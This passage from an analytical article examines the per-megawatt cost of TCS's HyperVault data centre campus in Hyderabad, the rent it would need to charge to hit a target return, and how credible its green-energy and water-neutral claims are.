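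The budget of ₹70,000 crore for 1 GW comes to ₹70 crore per MW. TCS's revenue for the June quarter, which it reported in both currencies, implies an exchange rate of ₹94.8 to the dollar. At that rate the cost is $7.4 million per MW, in line with The Next Web's conversion. (Hart's figure of $8.2 billion for the whole campus implies about ₹85 to the dollar, which was out of date.)

In October 2025 Krithivasan's estimate of $1 billion for 150 MW came to $6.7 million per MW. Suresh and Ishwarbharath (2025), in *India's TCS tops revenue estimates on banking segment strength*, give an exchange rate of ₹88.79 on the day he announced it, which makes ₹59.2 crore. (The earlier calculations used a rounder rate and came to ₹58.7 crore.) The increase since then has two parts:

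| | ₹ crore per MW | $ million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 estimate, at ₹88.79 to the dollar | 59.2 | 6.7 |
| Same dollar cost at ₹94.8 | 63.2 | 6.7 |
| September 2026 budget | 70.0 | 7.4 |

The weaker rupee accounts for ₹4.0 crore of the ₹10.8 crore increase, and an 11% rise in the dollar cost accounts for the other ₹6.8 crore. This split assumes that every cost moves with the dollar, but HyperVault will pay for land, labour and much of the building in rupees. If only half of the cost moves with the dollar, the exchange rate explains ₹2.0 crore, and the remaining increase is about 14%.

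That remainder may exist even if buildings have not become more expensive. Krithivasan gave a rough price for a phase, whereas the new figure is a ceiling for a campus that will take years to finish. If construction costs rise by 4% a year and HyperVault spends the money an average of three years from now, a building that costs ₹63.2 crore per MW today would be budgeted at about ₹71 crore. Interest during construction could add about ₹3 crore. "Build and manage" might also cover some running costs.

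The budget can't include the tenants' computers for the whole campus. At Bernstein's prices, those would cost about $20 billion, nearly three times the budget.

Nanda's estimate of ₹45 crore per MW now looks much too low as a guide to the full cost. The rupee's fall explains at most about ₹3 crore of the ₹25 crore difference. Nanda had excluded interest and may have excluded land, but those would not explain the rest.

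The more a building costs, the more rent HyperVault must charge to earn the same return. On the assumptions used earlier (rent for 15 years, running costs of ₹2 crore per MW and no loans), the annual rent needed for a 17% internal rate of return (IRR) is ₹15.7 crore per MW if the building costs ₹70 crore per MW, and ₹10.8 crore if it costs ₹45 crore. If HyperVault spent the full ₹70 crore and charged only ₹10.8 crore, its IRR would be 8.9%, below Anarock's 11.5% cost of capital. It would need to charge ₹12.3 crore to reach 11.5%.

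These figures are probably too pessimistic for the first building, which should cost less than the ceiling and avoid most of the later inflation. Still, OpenAI announced its contract seven months before TCS published the new budget. If they had already fixed a rent based on the 2025 estimates, HyperVault would bear the increase. If they waited for the design before setting the rent, as Nanda's remarks about matching rent to cost suggest, OpenAI would pay at least part of the increase.

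### Green power

TCS said the campus would "leverage green energy and water-neutral design principles". The Next Web points out that the company's stock exchange filing does not define either term. HyperVault could also follow such principles in its design without achieving any particular result.

A gigawatt of computers running at full load, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3, would use 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Solar farms in India average roughly a quarter of their rated output, so generating that much would take about 5.2 GW of panels. India is adding about ten times that much renewable capacity every year. The first 100 MW building would need about 520 MW of panels.

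How green the campus is depends largely on how HyperVault matches renewable supply to use. Under annual matching, it could buy a year's worth of solar power, sell the surplus at midday and run on the grid at night, when much of the electricity comes from coal. Under hourly matching, it would also need batteries, wind or hydroelectric power to cover the night, which costs more. Both approaches can carry the label "100% renewable". India's grid emits about 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, so a full campus with no green power would cause about 8 million tonnes of emissions a year.

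If renewable power is cheaper than grid power even when supplied around the clock, as Nanda said in 2025, HyperVault has a commercial reason to buy it. But TCS has not published the renewable share, the suppliers or the method of matching supply to consumption.

### Water

"Water-neutral" usually means that a site cuts its water use as far as it can and then replaces what it still consumes, for instance by refilling groundwater or restoring a lake. The claim is most meaningful when the replacement happens in the same river basin, because water saved in another state does not help people near the campus.

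How hard this would be depends on how the campus releases its heat. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about two-thirds of a kWh of heat. If HyperVault removed all the heat from 1 GW of computers by evaporation, it would need about 13 billion litres of water a year, or 36 million litres a day. That is enough for about 270,000 people at the Indian planning norm of 135 litres per person a day. HyperVault could use treated sewage for much of it, but replacing that much water every year would itself be a large project.

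With dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, the campus would need very little water. But Hyderabad reaches about 40°C in April and May, only about 5°C below the 45°C liquid that NVIDIA's newest racks can accept. Under the 2025 design, air cooling would also still handle up to 30% of the heat. HyperVault would probably need chillers or some evaporation for those months and for the air-cooled equipment. A mostly dry campus could be water-neutral fairly easily, but its electricity bill would be higher. TCS has not said which system it will use.

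The Next Web describes water consumption as the part of the announcement that "nobody in India has to prove". It contrasts this with the European Union, where data centres with at least 500 kW of computing power must report their water use, energy use and renewable share to a European database every year. The rule itself sets no penalty for failing to report.

India's stock market regulator requires large listed companies, including TCS, to publish their energy and water use and have outside assessors check the main figures. A campus of this size would also normally need an environmental clearance, and the application must state where the water and power will come from. But the yearly figures cover the whole company, and a company may leave out its subsidiaries. If TCS did so, outsiders could not tell how much water the Hyderabad campus had used.

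HyperVault's investors and tenants are in a better position to check. Part of TPG's money comes from its climate investment business, which has to show its own investors that the projects it backs are good for the climate. OpenAI or a hyperscaler could require hourly power data and metered water use in its lease, but neither investors nor tenants would have to publish what they found.
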